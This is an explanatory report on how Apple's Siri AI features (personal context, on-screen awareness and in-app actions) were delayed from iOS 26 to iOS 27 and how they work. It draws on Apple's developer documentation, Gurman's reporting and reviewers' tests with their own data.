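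The main addition in May was encryption for RCS, a messaging standard that iPhones use to exchange texts with Android phones. OSXDaily's *iOS 26.5 Update Released for iPhone & iPad with RCS Messaging* (2026) listed it alongside the wallpaper and the changes to Maps. Apple labelled the encryption a beta and said it would reach users over time through the phone networks that supported it. Apple was therefore willing to release an unfinished feature to the public in stages, but it did not do this with the new Siri features that month.

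By then few people expected anything from iOS 26.6. Its first beta came out in May, and PhoneArena's *Apple releases iOS 26.6 beta 1, which surprisingly has a new feature* described an alert for people who reach the limit on blocked contacts, which some reports put as high as 20,000. MacTrast's *iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6 Now Available to the Public* reported that the finished update came out nearly a month after iOS 26.5.2.

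The only change in iOS 26.6 that may have been related to Siri was to Spotlight, the iPhone's built-in search. Apple wrote that the update "optimizes the Spotlight index to prepare for iOS 27". An index lets a phone find a message or file without reading through everything stored on it, and a Siri that answers from personal data needs something similar. Apple did not explain the change, which could also have been meant for ordinary search.

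### The move of every feature to iOS 27

In the last week of March, the week iOS 26.4 came out, news outlets began reporting that all the Siri features from 2024 would come in iOS 27. Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026), dated 26 March, described a "Siri overhaul" as part of iOS 27. That could have meant only the chatbot that Bloomberg had been reporting since January as planned for iOS 27, so it did not settle which release would include the 2024 features. On 30 March, MacRumors wrote that Gurman had said the week before that iOS 27 would include both the chatbot app and all the 2024 features.

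The iOS 26.5 beta then made this much more plausible. 9to5Mac wrote that "all signs point to putting everything inside iOS 27". It added that Apple could still have released the features in an iOS 26 update if they had been in good shape before September, so their absence suggested that Apple wanted more time to work on them. iDrop News was less ready to rule out iOS 26.5 and also mentioned iOS 26.6, but it too thought iOS 27 more likely.

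On 11 February, some features might still have arrived in March, but about six weeks later there was little reason to expect any of them before September. Gruber's early doubts about a May release so close to WWDC proved justified, although it is unclear whether the timing of WWDC or the state of the software mattered more to Apple.

Apple did not comment publicly on the change at the time. It confirmed the new plan only on 8 June, when it announced Siri AI as part of iOS 27, with a public beta due in July and the finished version in the autumn, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). It is still unknown when Apple gave up on a spring release. It could have decided at any time between the February report and late March, or it could have let the May date pass without a formal decision.

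### Mike Rockwell's explanation

Mike Rockwell, who had taken charge of Siri in 2025, explained the long wait at Apple's press talk after the June 2026 keynote, as reported in 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. He said that the year before, Apple had built a first version that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri". That version added tool calling, which lets a language model use other software, for example to look up a calendar entry, and work with the result.

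Rockwell said this version worked but did not deliver the experience Apple wanted. The team chose its other, more ambitious design and, in his words, "tore it to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up". The result had its own app, could work with images as well as words, and behaved the same across Apple's devices.

Rockwell's 2026 account probably refers to the switch from V1 to V2 that Federighi had described a year earlier, but the two men explained it differently. Federighi said the first design never became reliable enough, while Rockwell said it worked but Apple wanted something better. Federighi had also described V1 as roughly half of V2, which is hard to reconcile with Rockwell's description of tearing Siri to the ground. Rockwell may have been including later work, since the rebuilt Siri runs on models that draw on Gemini and Apple announced its agreement with Google only in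 January 2026.

If Rockwell meant the decision of spring 2025, his explanation accounts for Siri's absence from iOS 18 but not from iOS 26.4, because Apple was already working on the new design when Bloomberg reported the March 2026 target. The software that employees tested in February also used the new architecture, so its slow answers, mishandled queries and needless handoffs to ChatGPT were problems with the rebuilt Siri, and Rockwell did not address them in his remarks.

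The first reading of Rockwell's remarks fits the reporting better than a second, which is that Apple might have dropped the upgrade planned for iOS 26.4 to concentrate on the larger one. The second reading would explain why no part of the upgrade appeared in the spring. Rockwell's "incremental" also fairly describes what Gurman expected in iOS 26.4, an upgrade with the old interface and no chatbot, and TechRadar, whose staff also attended the talk, dated the first version to 2025 in *‘We tore it to the ground’*. But Gurman reported that the March target still stood in January 2026 and that engineers were preparing the features for iOS 26.5 in February, which would be strange if Apple had abandoned that version in 2025.

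Rockwell's account and Gurman's can both be true, since an assistant that is slow and makes mistakes also fails to deliver the intended experience. But Rockwell described a company that could have shipped something and chose to wait for a better version, while Gurman's sources described one that was struggling to make its software work. Rockwell was presenting a new product to the press and had good reason to prefer the first account. TechRadar thought the rebuild was probably the right choice but questioned the explanation, because a company with Apple's experience might have been expected to know from the start what a real AI assistant would require.

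### The arguments for and against releasing Siri in parts

The main argument for a staged release is that people get finished features sooner. It can also keep one broken feature from delaying the others or spoiling a whole launch. Christoffel was at first sympathetic to Apple's approach and saw benefits in Apple Intelligence being "a gift that keeps giving".

iOS 18 gives this argument some support. People could use the writing tools and reach ChatGPT through Siri from late 2024. If Apple had held back the whole of Apple Intelligence until its last promised feature was ready, they would have waited until September 2026. Staging also kept the unreliable Siri features away from customers without delaying a photo tool that did not depend on them.

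The benefit is less clear within Siri. The photo tool can work while Siri's search of messages is broken, but the three Siri features rely on one another and on the same underlying system, so a slow model slows everything that uses it. Gurman reported that personal context was further behind than the rest, so Apple might have been able to release some simpler in-app actions in May. Nobody outside the company knows whether those were ready. Apple released no part of the three features in the spring, so the February plan was never really tested.

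Apple instead contained the faults by giving all of Siri AI to a small group first. Developers had it from June and public testers were due to get it in July, so volunteers who knew that test software might fail could run into its problems for about three months before the general release. Customers who installed an ordinary update in May would have been less forgiving, even if Apple had labeled the feature a "preview".

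In November 2024, Christoffel argued against releasing Siri in parts on the grounds that people ask an assistant to do something only if they trust that it can. Many had stopped asking Siri for things after it failed, and he predicted in 9to5Mac that this would happen again. When Siri improves a little at a time, someone who gave up in October has no obvious reason to try again in December, and most people cannot keep track of which update added which ability. One large launch at least gives everyone the same reason to try again.

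The new look in iOS 18.1 made this worse. A second 9to5Mac article from November 2024 argued that Apple should have kept the old design until major new functions were ready. An empty text field invites people to type as they would to a chatbot, but Siri could not respond like one. Apple's advertising had also shown features that were still months away. This objection is narrower than Christoffel's and, judging by iOS 18, stronger. Apple could have released small improvements without much harm if it had presented them as such, but it made Siri look like a new assistant before those functions arrived.

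Christoffel's prediction about users is more difficult to check. A proper test would count how many people who had stopped using Siri came back after each update. Reviews are a poor substitute, but Christoffel's are interesting because he had made the argument. On 1 April 2026, when a spring release had become very unlikely, he wrote in *iOS 27’s new Siri is coming* (Christoffel, 2026) that the rumoured changes could be well worth the wait. In July, after a month with the beta, he wrote in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* (Christoffel, 2026) that the combined release had met his main hopes.

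That is good evidence about the software but weak evidence about trust, because Christoffel writes about Apple for a living and would have tried the new Siri however often the old one had let him down. In 2024 he was worried about the people who would not bother. The September release was not entirely smooth for them either. Apple started with English and left five more languages for October, according to *Siri AI launches in English this month* (Mendes, 2026). A week after the release, a MacDailyNews headline described many people as still waiting for it or complaining about it (*Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting*, 2026).

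## Personal context: answering from a user's messages, mail and photos

Of the three features Apple promised in 2024, Mark Gurman singled out personal context in February 2026 as "especially likely to slip." His example, which Thurrott's *Apple’s Big Siri Update May Not Be Ready for iOS 26.4* quoted, was asking Siri to "search old text messages to locate a podcast shared by a friend" and play it immediately. Siri has to interpret the request, search the phone, choose the right item and hand it to an app, and a mistake at any step produces the wrong podcast or none.

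Apple explained much of this process in June 2026, when it wanted developers to make their apps work with Siri AI. It said less about how its own apps do this, so outsiders have to infer some of the steps.

### How Siri finds a friend's podcast

Suppose someone says, "Play the podcast Sam sent me." Models on the phone turn the speech into text, as Craig Federighi explained at a press talk reported by 9to5Mac. Siri then has to work out that Sam is a person, that "sent me" refers to a message, and that the user wants to listen to something. Apple calls matching spoken words to a particular item "entity resolution". Apple's developer talk *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* demonstrates it with a sample messaging app. When someone asks to open a conversation with a contact named Glow, Siri finds the matching contact and fills in its details for the app.

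If the phone has two contacts named Sam, Siri may show a list and ask which one the user means, according to a second developer talk by Apple (2026). Apps can reduce how often Siri has to ask by reporting what users do in them. If a messaging app reports each message a user sends, Siri can learn which app the user prefers for each contact. Apple documents all of this, but not where the interpreting happens, which can be on the phone or on a server.

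Siri then searches the Spotlight index, which Apple rebuilt for Siri AI, according to MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026). The index supports semantic search, which matches by meaning as well as by exact words. A search for the word "podcast" alone could miss Sam's message, which may contain only a link and "you'll love this". In Apple's own example, a request for messages "about movies" finds messages that mention film titles. Apple has documented this search for apps that add their content to the index. It probably treats links in its own Messages app in much the same way, but that is an inference.

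Apple has explained least about how Siri chooses between several matches. For example, Sam may have sent three podcasts over two years that all fit the request. Siri can ask the user to pick between similar items, but Apple's talks give no rule for when it should ask rather than take the best match. It presumably weighs the date, the sender and the wording. John Gruber has worried about Siri finding a flight from 2019, which could happen if Siri ignores the date, because an old booking matches a question about "the flight" just as well as the current one.

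Apple's documentation on handing requests to an app includes a sample request very close to Gurman's example, "Play that playlist Glow sent me." Siri gives the audio app a structured description of what to look for, which can be a link, and the app finds and plays the item. The sample app is a fictional music player, so it is again an inference that Apple's Podcasts app works this way.

Apple also demonstrated almost the whole sequence at WWDC. In Tom's Guide's *I saw the new Siri AI in action at WWDC*, an Apple representative asked which podcast their sister had recommended recently, and Siri found the answer in a text message. The user could then say "Play it". Tom's Guide described the demonstrations as "very much rehearsed" and said Siri could be slow with certain tasks. Using two commands was also easier than Gurman's version because the user saw the podcast's name before anything played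 and could have corrected a wrong choice.

### The system orchestrator

Siri AI's system orchestrator, which runs on the device, coordinates these steps. Federighi said it can use the Spotlight index for personal content, whatever is on the screen, and the App Toolbox, which provides access to actions inside apps. Apple says the index and the toolbox work entirely on the device, as do the models that recognise speech, produce Siri's voice and read text on the screen.

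A model on the phone handles some requests entirely, without sending them to a server. Federighi said the orchestrator contacts a larger model on Private Cloud Compute when it determines that a question needs more intelligence. Amar Subramanya said the aim was to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. The largest model is for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning or using several tools in a row. If the answer depends on current events, Siri also gets information from a separate Apple service for knowledge about the world.

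*Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes a demo in which Mike Rockwell used several of these parts together. He asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri collected the dishes from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri used the knowledge service. Rockwell did not have to tell Siri where to look, although the first question needed only his own data and the second needed outside information.

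The index stays on the phone, and searching it there limits how much data has to leave the device. A request that goes to a server may still include some of the index's contents, and Apple did not say in its June announcement which kinds of personal request need a server. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life* identified access to personal data as the catch, because an assistant that carries out tasks across apps needs data that Apple has restricted for years.

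The orchestrator also has to choose between the phone, the servers and the knowledge service, and it can choose wrongly, as it did in February's internal builds when Siri passed requests to ChatGPT unnecessarily.

### Why errors multiply

A request with several steps is much harder to complete reliably than setting a timer, because every step has to succeed. Apple has not published success rates for the separate steps, but suppose there are four, and each succeeds 95 percent of the time when the ones before it have gone right. The whole request then succeeds about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). Almost one request in five fails, even though each step would seem fairly reliable if tested alone.

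To get the whole request right 95 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98.7 percent of the time. If each step succeeded only 90 percent of the time, the whole request would succeed 66 percent of the time. Bloomberg reported a similar failure rate, about a third, in June 2025 for the earlier version of the features. The match proves nothing about the actual software, but a system can fail that often even when each step usually works.

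Siri can avoid some failures by asking a question, such as "Which Sam?" The user can answer in a few seconds, which is better than having the whole request fail because Siri guessed wrong. But too many questions make an assistant tiresome, and Apple advises developers to use them sparingly.

Requests that collect several items are harder in another way. If six friends each wrote about a dish, and Siri found each message 95 percent of the time, it would find all six only about 74 percent of the time, assuming the misses were unrelated. The user might not notice a missing dish, because a list of five looks complete. A mistake with the podcast request is obvious because the wrong episode starts playing.

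Apple advises developers to test an action by itself first, without Siri, then check its settings in the Shortcuts app, then use Spotlight to confirm that the right content is in the index, and only then try the full spoken request. A developer who started with the spoken request would see that Siri had played the wrong thing but would not know which step had failed.

iOS 27 also has a related feature that needs fewer steps. When someone calls a business, Call Context looks for a relevant booking or confirmation number and displays it during the call. Apple (2026) says it goes by who the user is calling, not by what they say, and runs entirely on the device. The number dialled identifies the business, so there is no spoken request to misread. The blogger podfeet described it working in podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*: while a call to a Las Vegas hotel was still ringing, the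 screen showed the confirmation number from an email and the date of the reservation.

### From the 2024 promise to iOS 27

Semantic search was already part of the feature Apple announced in June 2024. A year later, Federighi told Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal that the 2024 videos showed "real working software" with "real semantic search", according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025). If so, Apple already had a version that worked on camera and spent the next two years making the search and everything around it reliable.

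By February 2026, Apple employees could turn on a "preview" of the feature in internal builds. It was meant to draw on data such as text messages and emails. Gurman did not say how often it found the right item, so it is impossible to say exactly how much Apple improved it between February and September.

The iOS 27 version covers all the sources Apple named in 2024. Apple's announcement lists messages, emails and photos "and more", and gives examples such as a restaurant a friend recommended by message or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* (2026) adds files and notes, and names Calendar among the apps that feed the Spotlight index. Reminders is also a source, since podfeet received an answer that cited a reminder.

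MacRumors also listed sample questions that vary a lot in difficulty. "What's the door code Sarah texted me?" requires finding one fact in one message. For "Who did I have lunch with two Tuesdays ago?", Siri has to work out the date and then find a calendar entry, a message or perhaps a photo that shows who was there. If the phone has no record of the lunch, Siri should say it doesn't know.

### Data from other companies' apps

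Siri can also draw personal context from other companies' apps, but only if their developers connect them to Spotlight. A developer first describes each piece of content as an "entity", with its type, an identifier and properties such as a title or date. The entity should fit one of Apple's schemas, which are ready-made descriptions of common things like messages, contacts and documents. The developer then adds it to the index and marks which properties Siri may search, such as the text of a message. The app also has to keep the index current, or Siri may miss new content and find things the user has deleted.

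Some content is unsuitable for indexing because there is too much of it, it sits on a server, or it changes too quickly. For such content, Siri can pass the user's words to the app, which runs its own search. Apple warns that this loses the ability to match by meaning, so a request for messages "about movies" would work only as well as the app's search.

Gurman's example works for someone whose friends send podcasts through Apple's Messages. But podfeet, for instance, mainly uses Telegram to text friends and family, and Siri can search those conversations only if Telegram makes them available.

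Developers were also confused about what indexing would achieve. In *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an app about a university campus complained that Siri AI ignored the app's content. The developer gave the example of a disabled user asking for the accessible entrance to a building called Orton Hall. The entrance was in the Spotlight index and a typed search found it, but Siri searched the web or said it could not answer.

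Apple replied in the thread that Spotlight works as a database, and that Siri cannot answer a question about a building just by reading its properties. The developer would have to build an action for that exact question. This seems to conflict with Apple's talk, in which the engineer said that Siri can search indexed content, reason over it and "use it to answer questions". The schemas may explain the difference. Apple has one for messages, and the talk used a messaging app, while a campus building may not fit any of the types that Siri understands. The developer suspected something similar. If that is right, personal context will work well for apps that resemble Apple's own and poorly for more unusual ones, even if their developers do the same work.

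The first reported successes with other companies' apps came in the third developer beta of iOS 27. On 7 July, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that Siri could get an electric car's remaining charge from the car's app. Two people had posted working examples, but a colleague of Lovejoy's tried it with his own car and failed. Battery levels were the only kind of information anyone had seen Siri retrieve, although Lovejoy expected more to turn up. A battery level is also much simpler to find than a friend's message, because it has only one current value and Siri doesn't need to search through years of text.

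### Tests with people's own data

The evidence about the released version consists of individual reviewers' impressions. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of the same personal requests on many people's phones. Such a test would be awkward to run because everyone's data is different and only the owner can easily tell whether an answer is right.

Technology writer David Pogue ran the largest informal test, putting 125 requests to the final version in release week. They ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reported that Siri had impressed Pogue. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed with Pogue that Siri really works and called it "not perfect, but it's quite good".

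Pogue then published *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), a log of his requests from one busy day when he flew to a festival in Texas. The log is more useful than a general verdict because it gives the questions and the answers. The table combines the log's personal requests with those that podfeet described in October and those in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026), published in November.

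| Reviewer | What the reviewer asked for | What Siri did |
|---|---|---|
| Pogue | The time of his flight | Gave the flight number and scheduled departure |
| Pogue | His membership number with a hotel chain | Gave a number |
| Pogue | The email about his wife's festival registration | Found an email about her companion ticket |
| Pogue | The photo of him with Tim Cook | Found nothing |
| Pogue | Photos of him at Apple Park | Found them |
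| Pogue | The barbecue restaurant from his last visit to Austin | Named one, based on his photos |
| Pogue | What job a man who had emailed him held at CNN | Gave the job and the years, from the email |
| podfeet | Whether podfeet had ever donated to the app Blip | Cited a thank-you email and a completed reminder |
| podfeet | When an Apple order would arrive | Gave the pickup date and time, with a link to the email |
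| Persaud | The dates and place of an upcoming holiday | Found both in email within seconds |
| Persaud | Airport transfers, with the holiday booking on screen | Found a friend's message in a group chat |

The restaurant answer is the most impressive, because Pogue did not mention photos and Siri had to work out that they might contain the answer. He later found the picture himself. The flight question was easier than Apple's 2024 example, "When is Mom's flight landing?", because Pogue asked about his own flight and wanted the scheduled departure, not a live arrival time. Persaud's group chat example is the closest to Gurman's podcast example, because Siri had to find something a friend had written, but it did not then have to play anything.

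Siri couldn't find photos of Tim Cook because Pogue had never labeled Cook's face with his name in his photo library. When Pogue asked for pictures taken at Apple Park, Siri found them. This failure is tolerable for someone who knows the photo exists and can think of another way to ask. It would be worse for someone who wasn't sure, and who might take "I couldn't find any" as proof that no photo exists.

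Other problems arose before Siri reached anyone's data. Persaud found that it sometimes showed that it was listening but went silent after the question, often enough "to be a trend". It also confused requests meant for an Apple Watch with requests meant for the phone. When podfeet asked for reminders while out walking, Siri usually created them but sometimes required the iPhone to be unlocked first, with no pattern that podfeet could find. Perhaps a security check applied to only some requests.

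These eleven requests from three reviewers are good evidence that personal context works on ordinary phones, but they are too few to establish how often it works. The examples are specific, the reviewers used their own mail and photos, and two of the three said in their headlines that they would cover failures as well as successes. However, reviewers tend to write about the answers that surprised them, and Pogue said he had deliberately picked a hectic day to show Siri's potential.

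Reviewers who were less impressed by the rest of Siri AI also valued personal context. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, judged Apple's underlying models to be worse than its competitors' and could not see Siri replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple knowledge questions. But he counted personal context, Siri's place in the operating system and its access to apps among the advantages that no other company could match. A stronger model is little help in finding a hotel number if it cannot search the phone that stores it.

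The reviewers also had to get used to asking Siri for things. Snell wrote that he had trained himself so thoroughly not to use Siri that he struggled to remember to use it when he wasn't testing it. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, had the same difficulty and blamed fifteen years of Siri not reliably doing what Apple advertised. Heer now found Siri "really capable", though it took several seconds to pause a recording.

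## On-screen awareness: acting on what the display shows

On-screen awareness deals with things the user is already looking at, so Siri has much less to search through than when it uses personal context to find things elsewhere on the phone. The hard part is working out what words like "this", "his" and "here" refer to.

In 2024, Apple gave the example of a user asking Siri to add a friend's texted address to "his contact card". Siri has to pick out the friend's address, although the conversation may also show a restaurant's address. It then has to change the right card. "His" probably means the person who sent the message, but in a group chat it could mean someone else, and the name at the top of the screen may match two contacts. A user would probably notice if Siri played the wrong podcast, but may not notice a wrong address until a parcel goes to the wrong house.

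### Reading the screen and asking the app

An assistant can learn what is on a screen in two ways. It can read the words or recognise the objects in an image of the display. This works in any app without help from the developer, but gives the assistant only what is visible. Or the app can supply a structured description of its content, such as a message with its sender and date. This is more exact and can include details that the screen does not show, but the developer has to add support for it.

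iOS 27 uses both. In a talk for developers at WWDC 2026, Apple engineer Antonio Cancio explained that Siri has some understanding of the text on the screen whenever someone starts a request, but that it is "limited to exactly what's in the pixels". Cancio's example was a sample music app showing the tracks of an album. If the app supplies nothing more, Siri cannot act on the tracks, and it may be unable to say anything about the artist if the artist's name is not on the screen. Once the developer labels the tracks as entities, the same kind of structured description that apps add to the Spotlight index, Siri can answer detailed questions about them and carry out a request like "Play the third one".

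Siri therefore reads the screen by default and supplements that with any structured content an app provides. Cancio did not explain what Siri does when the two conflict.

According to Apple's documentation, the data behind an app's interface is private to the app, so the developer attaches an entity to each part of the interface that displays content. When an app draws many items in a single view, such as sticky notes on a board, the system queries the app for the items inside a certain rectangle or the ones the user has selected. The app returns each item's identifier, its position and whether it is selected. Siri can then interpret "the third one" as the third item in the order on the screen. For long lists, the system fetches identifiers only as it needs them, and Siri can still find items that the user selected and then scrolled out of view.

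Cancio warned that if Siri takes too long to make sense of the entities, it may ask the user to clarify or "play something else entirely", and people may then give up. Developers can reduce the delay by letting Siri fetch a short text description of each entity instead of the full record.

The address example probably needs both methods. An address is ordinary text, so Siri could in principle read it off the screen and copy it. "His" is harder to interpret, because the screen shows only a name, while the messaging app has a record of who sent the message. Apple's documentation describes how apps can convert their records of people and places into standard forms that other apps can use. According to that documentation, Maps cannot produce directions from a picture of a landmark. Apple's own Messages app presumably identifies the sender for Siri. But PhoneArena's *Apple releases iOS 26.5 Beta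 1 and once again, we are disappointed* retold the example with a WhatsApp message, in which case Siri might need WhatsApp's developers to supply the sender's identity.

Developers can attach the same labels to things that are not on the screen. When Siri reads out a message through AirPods, it uses the label to identify which message "reply" refers to. Siri does the same for "Snooze it" when an alarm is ringing and "Play the live version" when a song is playing.

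### From the first developer tools to February 2026

Apple gave developers some of these tools long before Siri could use them. MacRumors' *Apple Preparing for Upcoming Siri Onscreen Awareness Feature* (November 2024) reported that the iOS 18.2 betas let developers make the content on their apps' screens available to Siri. The beta didn't include the feature itself, and TechRadar's *Apple is currently levelling up Siri’s ‘onscreen awareness’* said it might arrive with iOS 18.4. Apple was also testing a ChatGPT connection that let Siri answer questions based on screenshots before it had on-screen awareness of its own.

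Apple took another partial step in 2025, when iOS 26 extended Visual Intelligence, a tool for identifying things through the iPhone's camera, to screenshots. Engadget's *iOS 26 screenshots could be an intriguing preview of Apple's delayed Siri* likened the feature to on-screen awareness but called the two "not quite the same". One difference is that people had to take a screenshot first, whereas Apple had promised they could just speak.

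On 11 February 2026, Gurman mentioned on-screen content only once, when he recalled what Apple had shown in 2024. He reported specific faults or delays for the other two features but none for this one. The general complaints about slow answers and mishandled queries could have applied to questions about the screen, but Gurman did not say whether testers had tried any. The feature may have had fewer problems than the other two, or his sources may not have mentioned it.

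Some coverage blurred this difference. On 17 February, MacRumors listed all three features and then wrote that not all of them were working reliably. This fairly summarizes Gurman's report, but a reader could easily conclude that he had found problems with on-screen awareness in particular.

Gurman's newsletter that weekend was mainly about Apple's plan to remove old code from iOS 27 and make it run more efficiently, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 'Rave' Update to Clean Up Code, Could Boost Battery Life* (2026). MacRumors also reported that some Siri features were "now expected" in iOS 27 rather than iOS 26, which is firmer than the "possibly" of a few days earlier, but it did not name them. It described the delayed software as a "chatbot-style Siri" that Apple had announced in June 2024, although Apple had announced no chatbot that year. MacRumors' summary therefore did not clarify the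 status of on-screen awareness.

Nothing in this reporting shows that on-screen awareness caused the delay. Apple may have held the feature back only because it depends on the other two.

### What Apple shipped in iOS 27

iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026) listed on-screen awareness among the features that Apple released on 14 September. Apple had described it in June as a way to ask questions about what is on the screen. In its example, someone receives a text about a potluck with friends, brainstorms with Siri about what to bring and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Mike Rockwell's potluck demonstration was different, because Siri had to search for several messages to find out what other people were bringing.

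The potluck example is more forgiving than the address example because many dishes would be reasonable and Siri only has to add a recipe to Notes, while the address request has one right answer and changes an existing record. Apple's emphasis also shifted slightly. In 2024, Apple said in a passage quoted by Engadget that Siri would "understand and take action with users' content in more apps over time". In 2026, its description of on-screen awareness began with answering questions, though Craig Federighi also said in the announcement that the feature would help people take action across apps.

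MacRumors gave more examples, including "Summarize this", "Translate this menu" and "Explain what this chart is showing". Siri could probably handle these from an image alone. For "Can you give me directions here?", Siri must also recognise a place and pass it to a maps app. In its hands-on article, MacRumors wrote that people can ask where a photo they see on Instagram was taken. In its later guide, it added that the photo must contain something recognisable, which suggests that Siri identifies the place from the picture rather than getting the location from Instagram.

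People can also show Siri what they mean. The table lists the main ways to ask about something visible, including two that can involve the physical world.

| Device | What the user does | What Siri examines |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Asks a question while using an app | The current screen |
| iPhone | Selects text or presses and holds an image, then asks | The selection |
| iPad | Takes a screenshot and uses Visual Intelligence | The screenshot |
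| Mac | Presses a keyboard shortcut, selects something on the display and types a question | The selection |
| iPad and Mac | Control-clicks an image, a file or some text | That item |
| Vision Pro | Looks at something and asks | An app window or a physical object |
| iPhone | Opens Siri mode in the Camera app and taps the shutter button | Whatever is in front of the camera |

Selecting something first removes much of the guesswork, because "this" then means the selection. But it adds a step, which is awkward for anyone whose hands are busy. Sigue (2026), in *5 Ways You Should Be Using Siri's On-Screen Awareness Tool*, recommended the feature for editing photos and finding locations partly because it works hands-free.

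Siri mode in the Camera app is a separate feature, though it also works from images. It can estimate the nutritional content of a meal or help friends split a restaurant bill. No app can supply Siri with the contents of a plate of food, so Siri has to rely on the picture. Apple uses the name Visual Intelligence for both camera and on-screen uses, which makes the distinction harder to follow. According to Apple's developer documentation, Visual Intelligence can match app content to a person's surroundings or to objects on the screen, using a screenshot, photo or video as input.

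A successful camera test is therefore weak evidence of on-screen awareness. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* describes a reviewer photographing a large ship in the Italian port of Gaeta. Within seconds, Siri correctly identified it as the Palinuro, a three-masted training vessel of the Italian Navy. But recognising one large object in a photo is a different problem from deciding whose contact card "his" refers to.

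### Tests with real screens

The same reviewer tried this feature in July 2026 in a test version of iOS 27. While Apple Maps was showing a route from Gaeta to Rome over narrow mountain roads, the reviewer opened Siri without leaving the app, typed that "this route" had too many mountains, and asked for a way to spend more time on the motorway. Siri suggested driving south to the entrance at Cassino or further on to Capua, and created a route with several steps that opened in Maps. The reviewer called it "perfect" and said the Cassino entrance had turned out to be the right choice.

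MacStories credited both on-screen awareness and Siri's connection to Maps for the answer, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The reviewer named both cities, mentioned the mountains and specified the kind of road, so Siri could have given much the same answer without looking at the map. A stricter test would have been to say only "find me a flatter way than this", so that Siri had to get the start, the destination and the current route from the screen.

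Persaud's question about airport transfers, asked with a holiday booking on screen, came closer to this. But Siri also needed personal context to answer it, so the result does not show how well Siri handles screen reading alone. Neither reviewer reported trying Apple's original request to add an address to a contact card.

*Siri AI’s onscreen awareness can’t understand an AppEntity without a schema?*, a question on Apple's developer forum, shows more clearly where the feature stops working. The maker of a hiking and cycling app wanted people to be able to ask how far they had left to go without looking at the screen, so the developer created an entity containing the workout data and attached it to the app's interface. Siri could report the distance covered (0.21 miles) and the distance remaining (0.14 miles), which were both on the display, but not the heart rate or average speed, which were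 in other tabs of the same page.

The developer could see that the system had run the app's query for the workout entity, but Siri's answers contained only what was visible on screen. The developer suspected that Siri had ignored the entity because it did not use one of Apple's schemas.

That explanation is plausible and resembles the problem with the campus app whose building entrances Siri could not use. It is still a guess, because a mistake in the app's code could have had the same effect. Apple's documentation tells developers to use a schema if one matches their content and says that schemas improve Siri's responses, but it does not say that Siri will ignore everything else.

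Other developers raised similar concerns in a recorded question-and-answer session with Apple. One had a time-tracking app that did not quite fit the available timer and calendar types, and asked whether to use the closest match or leave schemas out for now. Another asked how to prepare an app whose main content and actions matched no schema.

For many apps, reading the screen will be enough. Siri can tell a cyclist the remaining distance as long as that number is on the display. But the developer wanted to help people who could not conveniently look at the screen, and these people would have to leave the app open on the right tab before setting off. As a workaround, the developer defined many separate commands that worked even when the app was not open. Siri matched these quite easily, but people had to include the app's name each time, which the developer thought sounded unnatural.

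## In-app actions: carrying out tasks inside apps

The hiking app's developer ended up with commands that worked only when people said the app's name. In 2024, Apple had promised that people would be able to ask in ordinary speech for hundreds of actions inside its own and other companies' apps. Both the developer's commands and the promised actions depend on App Intents, which has been part of iOS since iOS 16 in 2022, so apps could describe their actions long before the new Siri existed. Apple still had to get Siri to choose the right action and give it the right information.

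### How an app describes its actions

Siri cannot detect that a shopping app can track a parcel unless the app's developer declares it with App Intents. The Shortcuts app, Spotlight and widgets use the same declarations, according to an Apple engineer quoted in Cassinelli's *App Intents Is The Engine Behind Some of the Most Delightful Experiences*.

A description names an action, such as sending a message, and lists the inputs the action needs, such as a recipient and some text. It also specifies the type of each input. For example, the recipient must be a contact. Many inputs are entities, the same structured records that apps add to the Spotlight index. The description can also specify what the action returns, such as a photo or a calendar entry.

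When someone makes a request, Siri looks for an action that fits and fills in the inputs. It can take them from the person's words, the screen or personal data, and ask for anything that is missing. The app then runs its own code. Siri doesn't open the app and tap its buttons, as some AI agents do, so a redesigned menu won't break the request. But Siri can do only what the developer has declared. For example, it can't apply a filter in a photo app that declares only cropping.

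Developers can also require the user to unlock the phone before an action runs, or to confirm an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

### Find, edit and send

Gurman's example of an advanced command was finding an image, editing it and sending it to a contact. For a request such as "Find the photo of the dog on the beach, make it black and white and send it to Ana," Siri has to carry out three actions, and the second and third each use the result of the one before.

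| Action | Input from the request | Input from the previous action | Result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a photo | "The dog on the beach" | None | One photo | No photo matches, or twenty do |
| Edit the photo | "Black and white" | The photo found | An edited photo | The app has not declared that edit |
| Send a message | "Ana" | The edited photo | A sent message | There are two Anas, or Siri sends the original photo |

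Some of these failures stop the command, which is annoying but harmless. If the app never declared a black-and-white filter, Siri has nothing to call and should say so. If there are two Anas, Siri can ask which one. A wrong choice that looks valid is worse. If Siri picks a photo of a different dog, the editing action and the messaging app will both accept it, because each action checks only that its input is the right type and can't detect the mistake.

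The request also leaves out which messaging app to use and whether to save the edited picture over the original. People rarely think to specify such details, so Siri has to rely on habits and defaults. "Make it look nicer" would be harder still, because Siri would have to choose particular settings based on taste.

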